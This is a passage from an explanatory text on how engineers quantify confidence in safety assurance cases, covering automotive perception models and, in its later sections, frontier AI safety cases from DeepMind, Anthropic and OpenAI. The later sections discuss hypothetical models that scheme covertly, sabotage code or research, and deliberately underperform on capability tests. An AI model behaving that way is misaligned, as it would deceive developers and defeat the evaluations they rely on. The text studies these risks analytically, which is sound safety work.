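Projects could make the standard depend on the risk, for example by requiring more representative evidence before accepting a claim about a fatal failure as true. They would have to write these requirements down, because assessors could otherwise disagree about how much evidence is enough.

### Do the calculations work?

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviews twelve techniques for calculating confidence. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, and one uses weighted averages. The researchers who proposed each technique typically offered one worked example with a plausible result.

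Graydon and Holloway found only one experiment, in which 31 master's students judged short arguments. The students' judgements typically differed from the method's results by about one category on a five-point scale, and their own answers varied by about as much when they repeated the task. This was encouraging, but the experimenters had used the students' answers both to set up the method and to evaluate it. For another method, researchers surveyed 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation about it. Thirteen thought it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence, but the experts could not know from a presentation whether it did.

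The reviewers then tried to reproduce the original examples and change them slightly. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. For the other three, they had no suitable example to change.

One of their counterexamples applies a Dempster–Shafer method to a system with 21 hazards. With good evidence for all of them, the top claim scores 0.801 for sufficiency. They then replace the evidence for hazard 20 with mostly unfavourable evidence, which scores 0.05 for sufficiency and 0.90 for insufficiency. The top claim still scores 0.765, which the method treats as acceptable. When they then describe the first 19 hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score falls to 0.079 and the method rejects the argument.

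Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0, reviewers would already have rejected the claim about hazard 20 when they checked the logic. This answers the extreme case, but the protection then comes from the reviewers, not the calculation. They also argue that calculation can reveal a claim that reviewers accepted with less certainty than the others. This works only if people check the individual numbers, because a large total can hide a low one.

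The rule for sideclaims handles doubt about completeness better than another of the nine methods, in which confidence that a system is safe fell only from about 90.0% to 86.4% when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%. Bloomfield and Rushby would treat completeness as a sideclaim and multiply by the confidence in it. With 90% confidence in the rest of the argument, their result would fall from 89.9% to 0.09%.

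They are less convincing about how engineers divide up the hazards. Suppose an argument has two subclaims, with confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If the engineers split the first subclaim into ten, each still with 95% confidence, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived because arguments usually divide naturally, and a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole.

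Weighting the subclaims by risk is a better solution. If the two original subclaims each cover half the risk, the ten new ones share the first half, and the total remains 72.5%. The problem arises only when each subclaim has the same weight regardless of its risk. According to Graydon and Holloway, the weights were equal in every example they reviewed that gave weights for an argument over hazards.

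Hafver and colleagues list several new methods that other researchers have proposed in response to the critique, including the Bayesian-network model in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021).

Graydon and Holloway expected the objection that their counterexamples rely on unreasonable inputs, so they reused the original researchers' weights and formulas where they could. They accept that a method might be accurate in most cases despite failing in a few, but say its supporters would have to show this with experiments or historical studies.

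They suggest three tests for a method of calculating confidence. People who apply the method to the same argument should get similar results. Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should not produce very different levels of confidence. And systems with higher calculated confidence should go on to have fewer accidents.

Bloomfield and Rushby work through the counterexamples on paper, but their report includes no experiments of this kind. The accident test would be the most informative, but it would also be the hardest to carry out because accidents are rare and companies generally keep their safety arguments confidential.

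## When the confidence reached falls short

Kläs and colleagues require 99.99% confidence that their stop-sign recognizer misses at most 2 in 1,000 signs, so it must miss fewer than 149 in a test of 100,000 images. Suppose it misses 180. Its measured rate of 1.8 in 1,000 is within the limit, but a model exactly at the limit would miss 180 or fewer about 8% of the time, so the engineers have reached only about 92% confidence.

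The developers normally see a shortfall first, because they run the tests. An independent assessor should check their figure and the assumptions behind it. Whoever has the authority to approve the system can then refuse, ask for changes or approve a more limited use. In practice, though, people rarely have numbers for both the confidence required and the confidence reached.

### How practitioners judge confidence

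For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases, most often for cars or defence. The interviewees averaged 16 years' experience in assurance. Sixteen had reviewed cases and 14 had written them, but only five had approved one.

| Method | Practitioners who reported using it |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
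| Looking for defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists, often taken from standards | 9 |
| Questioning each step of the argument in turn | 5 |
| Numerical calculation, on a real system | 2 |

One practitioner's company had already written safety cases for several releases of its product when its staff first looked for defeaters. They found about 25 new problems, and about 12 of those were hard to fix. Practitioners complained that nobody knows when to stop looking.

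Thirteen of the 19 practitioners had a negative opinion of numerical methods. Eleven of them knew about the methods but had never used them on a real system, so most of the criticism does not come from experience. It is still reasonable, because Graydon and Holloway found so little evidence that the methods work. Some practitioners feared people would trust a number simply because it was a number. One expected a regulator to ask how the developers had proved their "86% confidence". The amount of work also put people off, since a full-size case can have about 500 nodes, and one method needs four numbers for each piece of evidence and three for each claim above it.

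More than half of the practitioners found the results hard to interpret. Nobody can tell whether a calculated confidence of 0.82, or even 0.87, is enough to put a system into service unless someone has already set a required confidence. This may help explain why only six practitioners had used a confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy a system, while 14 had used one to communicate with decision-makers and others.

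Diemert and his co-authors recruited participants through their own professional networks, and 13 of the 19 were in North America. They also asked open-ended questions, so some people may have forgotten to mention methods they use. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how common each method is across industry, but the reasons participants gave are still useful.

### Which doubts can remain

Some doubts will usually remain after a review, and the decision-maker needs a rule for dealing with them. Hafver and colleagues, who label each claim true, false or uncertain, would accept no argument that still contains an uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept some doubts, depending on how likely each is to matter, how bad the worst consequence would be and how many there are. They use four categories:

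- A **significant** doubt poses too much risk by itself. Engineers have to remove it or reduce its effect.
- A **minor** doubt poses little risk by itself, but many of them together might pose too much.
- A group of minor doubts is **manageable** if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
- Doubts are **negligible** if even a large number of them would not matter.

A finished assurance case may contain only negligible doubts and manageable groups of minor ones. For example, a tool that analyses code may leave some questions for people to settle, and they may get some wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10 such questions might be acceptable but 100 would not. Warnings about programming style could be negligible however many there are.

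A system that sometimes fails can still meet the stricter rule, because a claim can allow for failures. For example, "The detector misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000" can be true of a detector that sometimes misses signs. But a statistical test always leaves some doubt about whether the claim is true, so an assessor who follows Hafver and colleagues still has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to call it true. Both rules therefore depend on a chosen threshold.

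The more lenient rule lets people concentrate on the doubts that matter most, but they may count doubts as separate when they have the same cause. Twenty minor doubts about individual test images could all come from one mistake in the labelling instructions, and that mistake would be a significant doubt.

A third principle, recommended by the British nuclear study, is that people should be as confident as reasonably practicable. Developers would have to keep gathering evidence until the cost of more was out of proportion to the confidence it added. This cannot replace a required confidence, because more evidence might become too expensive while developers are still short of that level, at 92% for example. It works better alongside a required confidence, because developers could not stop as soon as they reached the threshold.

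Kläs and colleagues combine two rules for the failure rate in a similar way. Their assurance case has one branch for a numerical target and another for reducing the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Their example is a warning about a risk so low that people used to accept it without one. Even an unreliable warning is better than none, so the target can be lax, but under the second branch developers must still remove the faults they reasonably can.

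### More evidence or better evidence

If the stop-sign recognizer reaches 92% confidence instead of 99.99%, a larger test could raise the confidence without changing the requirement. The test would have to be much larger, though, because the measured miss rate is very close to the limit. A model that really misses 1.8 in 1,000 signs would have only about an even chance of passing a test of 700,000 images. Improving the model may be cheaper. A model that misses 1.2 in 1,000 would pass a test of the original size more than 99% of the time, although the engineers would need new images for it.

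Different evidence can help more than extra images of the same kind. Kläs and colleagues consider the case where 1 in 1,000 test images has the wrong label, and assume the worst, that each wrong label hides a miss. The engineers can then accept fewer than 64 misses instead of 149. If several people label the same images and compare their answers, the engineers may be able to show that wrong labels are rarer, and so accept more misses without testing new images.

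### A weaker claim

The same test result of 180 misses already gives 99.99% confidence that the model misses at most about 2.4 in 1,000 signs. The engineers could therefore claim this limit instead of 2 in 1,000.

If the engineers weaken the claim, the target failure rate changes but the harm that a missed sign can cause does not, so they have to show that the whole car is still safe enough. If another part of the car has a larger share of the permitted failures than it needs, they can move some of that share to the model in the fault tree. The regulators of Sizewell B relaxed the limit for its software on similar grounds. If nobody can make such an argument, the system is not safe enough, even though the weaker claim is true.

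### A narrower operating domain

Engineers can also keep the limit and reduce the range of conditions in which the claim has to hold. Herd and colleagues show why this can be worthwhile. They used their CUBICS method to study how well an object detector found people in a set of 10,000 driving images:

| Conditions | People in the images | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 65% | 0.0001 |
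| Clear day | 4,242 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 375 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Foggy dawn or dusk | 22 | 25% | 0.083 |

The detector does badly in fog at dawn or dusk, but the overall figure doesn't show this. When Herd and colleagues weighted the separate estimates by how often each situation occurs, they got the same 65%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty. For the other kinds of object they report, it was 15 to 25 times as high.

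One proposal is to improve the model where its performance is clearly poor, and to test more where it seems adequate but the evidence is thin. The proposal puts foggy dawns in the second group, but they belong in the first, because the detector found only 5 of the 22 people in those conditions. If the 22 cases were independent, a detector that finds 65% of people would do this badly less than once in 10,000 tries. The calculation is weaker if several people were in the same image, as they may have been, but there is already good reason not to use the detector at foggy dawns.

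Excluding the cases where the detector misses most people would raise the overall share only from 65.3% to 65.4%. An engineer who looked only at the average would miss the benefit, which is that nobody has to rely on the detector in those cases.

With a narrower domain, the car also has to notice when it leaves that domain. Kläs and colleagues assume that 1 in 2,000 uses of their recognizer are outside its domain, half of them because the car has left Germany. A satellite-navigation check that catches 99% of the cases outside Germany would raise the permitted miss rate inside the domain from about 1.5 to 1.75 in 1,000. They would not claim a number for more advanced detectors of unfamiliar images, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the domain, but they recommend using such detectors as a last line of defence.

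### A safeguard that catches 90% of failures

Adding a conventional safeguard around the model can lower the reliability required of the model without changing the safety target for the whole vehicle. Suppose a driverless shuttle may fail to brake for a pedestrian in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters. A learned model looks for pedestrians in camera images, and a simple radar system that brakes for any obstacle catches 90% of the pedestrians the model misses. The model may then miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and showing this at 95% confidence takes 3,000 test cases without a failure instead of 30,000.

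This assumes that the radar works equally well whatever made the model fail. But heavy snow might cover both the camera and the radar. Suppose a share $\beta$ of the model's failures comes from such common causes, and the radar catches none of these and 90% of the rest. The share of failures that gets past it is

$$\beta + 0.1\,(1-\beta)$$

| Model failures from common causes | Failures that get past the radar | Pedestrians the model may miss | Failure-free cases for 95% confidence |
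|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 14.5% | 1 in 1,450 | 4,300 |
| 20% | 28% | 1 in 2,800 | 8,400 |
| 50% | 55% | 1 in 5,500 | 16,500 |
| All | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Even a small share of failures with common causes removes much of the benefit. If the share is 20%, a better radar does not help much, because even one that caught every other failure would let that 20% through. The model could then miss no more than 1 pedestrian in 2,000.

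The engineers also need evidence that the radar catches at least 90% of the model's failures. A failure-free test of the model provides none, since it gives the radar nothing to catch. To show the 90% with 95% confidence, the radar would have to catch 29 failures out of 29. If the model misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, collecting 29 misses takes about 29,000 encounters, nearly as many as the engineers hoped to avoid. They could instead provoke failures, for example by dirtying the camera lens, but would then have to argue that these resemble real ones. Since the argument needs both claims, a 5% doubt about each could add up to 10%.

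Kläs and colleagues do a similar calculation for software that detects the stop-sign recognizer's errors. If the software catches 85 of 200 misses, or 42.5%, they can claim with 99.99% confidence only that it catches at least about 30%. That raises the recognizer's permitted miss rate from about 1.5 to 2.1 in 1,000. The car must also have a safe response to each warning, such as slowing down, handing control to the driver or switching to a simpler but proven algorithm.

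### ASIL decomposition

Safeguards can also change how rigorously engineers must develop the model. Under ISO 26262, they can divide a safety requirement between two parts that back each other up, which lets them develop at least one part to a lower level. This is called ASIL decomposition. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two new levels add up to the old one:

| Original level | Permitted pairs |
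|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

Engineers write the original level in brackets, so B(D) means level B work in support of a level D requirement.

The standard allows decomposition only if each part can meet the original safety requirement by itself and the engineers show that the parts are sufficiently independent. Decomposition does not change the limits on random hardware failures.

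The pair D and QM is attractive for a learned component because a conventional safeguard takes on all of level D and the model needs only ordinary quality management. But the shuttle's radar would probably not qualify as that safeguard, because a system that misses one pedestrian in ten does not meet the requirement by itself, however much it helps in the probability calculation. If the safeguard is good enough, the model can still be useful in other ways, such as by braking earlier and more gently.

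Two neural networks at B(D) would be harder to justify. They are not independent if developers trained both on the same images or if fog impairs both, and adding up the levels does not show this.

### Uncertainty wrappers

The remedies so far depend on what engineers know before the system goes into service. They can also estimate the chance of an error for each output while the system is running. An uncertainty wrapper is a layer of software around a model that does this without looking inside the model. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, describe how it works for traffic signs. Engineers build it in five steps:

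1. They list the conditions that could cause errors, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens.
2. They use a decision tree to sort images into groups with similar error rates.
3. They run the model on separate calibration images and count the errors in each group.
4. They calculate an upper bound on each group's error rate at a chosen confidence level.
5. They add an estimate of the chance that the system is outside its operating domain, for example from the car's location.

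In operation, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and returns that group's bound. People who know the application can read the tree and check whether it makes sense.

The result contains two probabilities, an uncertainty and a confidence level. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls an uncertainty estimate dependable if it is a justified upper bound at a given confidence level. Adler gives an example in *Das Spaltmaß für KI-Systeme* with a requested confidence of 95% and a resulting uncertainty of 32%. This means the output has at most a 32% chance of being wrong, with up to a 5% chance that this bound is too low.

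A system can reject any output whose uncertainty bound exceeds a limit, and brake or use a fallback. The claim in the assurance case then covers only errors in the outputs the system accepts. A stricter limit lets fewer errors through but also rejects more correct outputs, which can make a car stop too often to be useful.

Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, built wrappers for small neural networks that identify cell types in blood samples. They had samples from 100 healthy donors, with roughly 65,000 measured cells or other particles in each. They used 33 donors for training, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing, and set the confidence level at 99%. For one cell type, they used only groups with at least 200 measurements. Even if the network made no errors in a group of 200, the bound could not be lower than

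$$1 - 0.01^{1/200} \approx 2.3\%$$

A wrapper therefore needs many calibration cases per group before it can support a low error probability.

Jöckel and colleagues' simplest wrapper for this cell type had a Brier score of 0.00311. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. Letting the wrapper also use the network's own answer reduced the score to 0.00286, a modest improvement. All the donors were healthy, whereas doctors would use such a tool to look for disease. Jöckel and colleagues also did not build the part that checks whether a sample is outside the operating domain.

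As with CUBICS, the figure for a group can hide the effect of a condition that nobody included, such as glare. With 100 groups, each at 99% confidence, about one bound could be too low.

Groß and colleagues also estimate the chance of an error when the system combines its answers from several images. As with the aircraft sign detector, errors on successive images tend to occur together, so their separate probabilities cannot validly be multiplied. Using the lowest estimate does not require the errors to be independent, but that estimate tends to be too low. Using the highest is safer, but ignores any benefit from the additional images.

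Their wrapper instead learns from whole series of images. It uses the number of images, how many earlier answers agree with the combined answer, how many different answers the model has given, and how certain the agreeing ones were. They tested it on photographs of German traffic signs with simulated rain, fog and other problems. Combining answers over time made the model more accurate, and the additional information improved the uncertainty estimates.

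Standards for such estimates are still in development. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty*, a German project, contributes to ISO/IEC TS 25223, an international specification on uncertainty in AI systems.

### Confidence in an aircraft's position

An estimate for a single output does not show whether the whole vehicle is safe. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) tried to estimate the whole vehicle's safety directly in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*. Their unmanned aircraft taxied along a simulated runway and used a neural network and camera images to estimate its distance from the centreline.

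The claim was that the aircraft stayed within 2 metres of the centreline. A separate monitor calculated the probability that this was true at that moment and up to 2 seconds ahead. The researchers call this an assurance measure. The monitor was a Bayesian network that combined the current image, the neural network's estimates, the aircraft's recent movement and a check for unusual images. The system used the result to decide whether the aircraft should continue, slow down or stop.

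The claim no longer held once there was at least a 30% chance that the aircraft was more than 2 metres off the centreline. An aircraft 2 metres off is still on the runway, so this threshold is less lax than it may seem. It triggers a precaution and is not the confidence required to avoid an accident. The researchers and their industrial partners chose it by judgement, to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it too often.

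For one neural network, in three simulated conditions, the monitor detected every case where the aircraft was too far off and gave no false alarms. The network's own estimates detected 85% to 95% of those cases. Under an overcast midday sky, a second network's estimates detected only 1% of such cases. The monitor detected 99%, but it also gave a false alarm in 20% of the cases where the aircraft was close enough. The monitor was clearly useful when the network failed, although all the results come from a simulator.

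### Keeping the case up to date

Asaadi and colleagues intended assurance measures to be part of a dynamic assurance case, which people and software update after the system enters service. Software can recalculate the measures during a flight. The written argument is mainly meant to convince people, so the researchers think it makes more sense to revise it between flights. Six of the 19 practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed gave having a "live" case of this kind as a reason to write an assurance case.

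More recent work connects the updates to hazards and operating conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance turned the fault tree for their self-parking car into a Bayesian network, which updates the confidence in the training data, the model and the tests as the weather, the road and the car's speed change. They demonstrated this in a driving simulator but did not measure whether low confidence gave useful warning of failures.

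CUBICS can update its estimate of the failure rate in each situation as new results arrive, including results from "shadow mode", where engineers record the model's outputs but the car does not act on them. If the car estimates an 80% probability of rain and the model fails, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 trials, the estimates approached the true failure rates but remained more uncertain for rare situations.

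Herd and colleagues also tested what happens when the car misclassifies the conditions. They moved some of the results for clear days into the record for foggy dawns, which made the detector look safer in fog than it was. There were so few real results for fog that even a few misplaced ones had a visible effect.

The method also counts a missed pedestrian far away the same as one directly in front of the car, and it gives old results as much weight as new ones. If the model's performance gets worse, years of good results could keep the calculated confidence high when it is no longer justified.

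## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

Engineers can work out what happens when a sign detector fails because it does only one task. Users of a general-purpose model can have it write software, answer medical questions or operate a computer, so its developers cannot start from one predicted failure and trace its effect on one machine.

Companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, have still begun to write safety cases or documents much like them. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it externally in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own as "very low, but not fully negligible".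 Anthropic published longer risk reports in February and August 2026.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unfamiliar complexity.

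### Capability thresholds instead of risk levels

Because a company can test a model's capabilities but cannot rate failures in uses it does not know about, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* grades models by capability. If a model reaches the High threshold in a dangerous field, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

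OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, rates a model Critical for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

| | Part of a car or aircraft | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| What people grade | The effect of a predicted failure | What the model can do |
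| Examples of a grade | ASIL D, catastrophic | High, Critical |
| What the grade leads to | A level of rigour and often a target failure rate | Safeguards before release or during development |
| When the risk is acceptable | Often below a number, such as $10^{-9}$ per flight hour | When safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it |

A capability threshold does not account for exposure or controllability. Astra would get the same grade on an isolated computer as with access to a power company's network. One advantage is that a developer cannot lower the grade by promising good oversight. By contrast, Becker and colleagues' lane-centering hazard dropped from ASIL D to ASIL B on the assumption that the driver was paying attention. But a threshold only determines whether a model needs safeguards, not how often they may fail.

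A model can also cross a threshold while the risk stays low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold meant to give early warning should work this way, but this also means that crossing it does not show how high the risk is.

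Safety cases for general-purpose AI models use threat scenarios in place of predicted failure modes. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists three from Anthropic's August report: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In DeepMind's scenarios, a model sabotages code, research or decisions. Barrett and colleagues called these scenarios a useful start, but found no structured record of causes, consequences and severity, and no argument that the list was complete.

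### Confidence in a claim about cyberattacks

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and five co-authors, applies Assurance 2.0 to a template for a safety case about cyberattacks. The top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Its two subclaims are that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

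This is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model cannot do the harm. In a control argument, developers accept that the model could do the harm and rely on safeguards. In a trustworthiness argument, they rely on the model not to do the harm even though it could. Inability arguments can stop being available as models improve. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra lacks dangerous cyber skills, so confidence in the model's safety has to rest on another kind of argument.

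The researchers describe the same choice engineers face with a sign detector. A developer can make a strong claim, such as "The system poses no cyber risk", with lower confidence. Or it can claim that the probability of damage above a stated amount is below a stated percentage, probably with higher confidence. Frontier models had no standard like those for cars and aircraft, so their developers had to decide for themselves how much assurance was enough.

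### A panel of language models

Someone still has to assign a confidence level to each of the argument's lowest-level claims. For a cyberattack, that can mean estimating the probability of an event that has never happened. The researchers wanted other people to be able to reproduce the estimates and inspect the reasoning behind them.

In an ordinary Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. One study adapted this method by having language models play all the experts. It used the panel to estimate probabilities for defeaters of the cyber argument, each conditional on the available evidence. A reviewer who doubts an estimate can run the panel again, which is rarely possible with human experts.

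The panel of models could help a confidence method meet one of the tests that Graydon and Holloway proposed, that different people applying the method should get similar results. It would do much less to make those results accurate. Models that learned from largely the same text may share a mistaken view of what attackers can do, and repeating the exercise would reproduce the mistake. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people with different experience. The panel would need a good record on similar questions with known answers before an assessor used it, and few such questions concern catastrophic cyberattacks.

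### Seven components at 99.3%

The researchers then calculated what a small fragment of the cyber case would need. It had seven components, all necessary and treated as independent. To reach 95% confidence in the overall claim, they needed about 99.3% in each component:

$$0.993^7 \approx 0.952 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 7\times 0.007 = 0.951$$

Multiplying the confidences and adding the doubts give almost the same result here because the doubts are small. With 90% confidence in each component, which would be impressive for a prediction about future attackers, multiplying would give 48% confidence in the top-level claim and adding the doubts would leave 30%. Reaching 99% confidence in that claim would require about 99.86% in every component.

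The researchers think such confidence would be very hard to reach wherever a component depends on a judgement about the future, and harder still for a complete safety case. They leave open whether there is a practical way to reach the confidence needed for catastrophic harms. Making several diverse arguments for the same claim might help, as might including the probability in the claim and arguing for it directly.

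Even 95% confidence in the top claim would be difficult to interpret. The claim could be false without a disastrous attack following, so a 5% doubt about it does not mean a 5% chance of such an attack. To work out the risk from that doubt, somebody has to estimate how likely an attack would be if the claim were false, and how much damage it would do. The phrase "unacceptable cyber risk" doesn't specify either of these, or the limit above which a risk is unacceptable.

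The researchers still recommend Assurance 2.0 for frontier models, because trying to quantify confidence exposed weaknesses that developers could fix. They suggest prioritizing defeaters by how likely each one is to be right, how much it would damage the argument's logic or lower confidence in it, and how much work it would take to resolve. This can be useful even when nobody trusts the final percentage.

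### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind's safety case concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. It has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the setting it operates in.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, as its results on DeepMind's test tasks indicate.

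Barrett and colleagues report that DeepMind considers the model "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. DeepMind itself identified several defeaters and called them important, but expected the case to hold for the near future, including for immediate successors within four months.

Six reviewers each worked on the case for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft at the end. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They judged it as if it had supported a deployment decision, and set out to show that the system was not safe. This approach is good for finding flaws but not for reaching a balanced estimate. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, co-created the method they applied. The reviewers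 praised the clear argument and the public tests, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the field rather than a failing particular to DeepMind.

### Severity, exposure and controllability again

The safety case did not include an assessment of how serious its failure would be, so the reviewers made one using the three factors that determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL).

DeepMind had not set a threshold for "severe harm", and in another document had called doing so the "purview of society". The reviewers chose as their threshold losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

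Exposure could be high because the case covered "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees, and billions of people use its products.

**Controllability.** This was uncertain, because DeepMind had not described the oversight in enough detail and acknowledged that it might fail.

The reviewers concluded that the case needed the rigour appropriate to high criticality. Under the car standard's calculation, the rating would depend heavily on the missing details. The highest severity gives ASIL D with high exposure and poor controllability (S3, E4, C3), but only ASIL A with low exposure and normal controllability (S3, E2, C2). Even ASIL D would probably be too lenient, because the standard's top severity class, S3, covers one death as well as a thousand.

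The reviewers found no criticality class in the published case and no numerical target for reducing the risk. They write that it is therefore "not possible to determine what level of evidence quality would be sufficient". For example, 3,000 test cases without a failure would be ample evidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 100, but almost worthless as evidence that it is below 1 in a million. Without a limit, nobody can say whether the test was large enough. Non-statistical evidence has the same problem, because a criticality class would determine how thorough the developers' analysis has to be and who should check it.

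### Moderate for narrow claims, weak for broad ones

The reviewers could still judge which claims the evidence supported best. They asked whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They considered how well the tasks represented the ability in question, how clearly the model had performed poorly on them, and how far the results would carry over to real use. Their scale had five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

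| Ability | Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| Stealth | It lacks the top human-level stealth that matters in deployment | Weak |
| Situational awareness | It does not reliably show the specific behaviours that the tests measure | Moderate |
| Situational awareness | It lacks the basic situational awareness that matters in deployment | Weak |

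The safety case needs the broad claims, and those have the weak grades.

Barrett and colleagues gave no point estimates in their main findings because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and a more precise total would not settle the main disagreement, which was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who did the grading found that it forced them to examine the evidence properly, but that the results were not directly useful. The team did not calculate confidence in the top claim because the argument had unresolved defeaters.

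One defeater concerns the first branch, the theory that severe harm requires stealth. The reviewers point to the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more, without anyone hiding anything. They also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million in 2012 after a bad software release, although that is below their $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, so they provide little evidence about scheming. But the top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". That claim does not mention scheming, so the CrowdStrike case does count against it.

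The total confidence depends heavily on confidence in the theory. Suppose, for illustration, that assessors are 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness. Lacking either is enough, so if the two judgements are independent, multiplying the two 20% doubts gives a 4% doubt, and confidence in the second branch is 96%. If the assessors are only 60% confident in the theory, Bloomfield and Rushby's rule reduces the total to about 58%. The two judgements are probably not independent, though, because a model that deliberately did badly on one set of tests might do so on the other.

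### "Low" and "very unlikely"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) expresses most of its confidence in words. For misalignment, it has eight main claims:

| Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context | Low |
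| Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely to be mitigated |
| Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely to be mitigated |
| The analysis of threats | Sufficient |
| Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered deliberately | Low |

Four arguments support the third claim. Two conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely", based on earlier models and on Anthropic's alignment assessment. The other two conclude that it is "somewhat unlikely", based on experiments with deliberately bad training and on how the company trained these models. Together, the four arguments are supposed to justify the conclusion that it is "very unlikely".

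That is reasonable if the arguments would go wrong for different reasons. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. Multiplying the four doubts gives

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.35 \times 0.35 \approx 0.5\%$$

If the arguments all share one weakness, however, the safe figure is the lowest individual doubt, 20%. A flaw in the alignment assessment could have affected the earlier models too, so the arguments seem likely to share some weaknesses. Both 0.5% and 20% could be described as "very unlikely", so a decision-maker ought to know which is meant.

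The overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" between the February and August reports, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A scale of words can therefore record a change, but the two ratings do not show how much the risk changed or what rating would have made Anthropic withdraw a model.

### What METR agreed with

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

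Someone can accept a conclusion and still reject the argument for it. An engineer might believe that a bridge is safe because similar bridges have stood for years, yet reject a faulty calculation of its strength. The point about detection is more serious, because if Anthropic's methods would probably have produced reassuring results for a more dangerous model too, those results are weak evidence that the risk is "low" rather than something worse.

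Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, but it made no redactions, and they changed no conclusions during that process.

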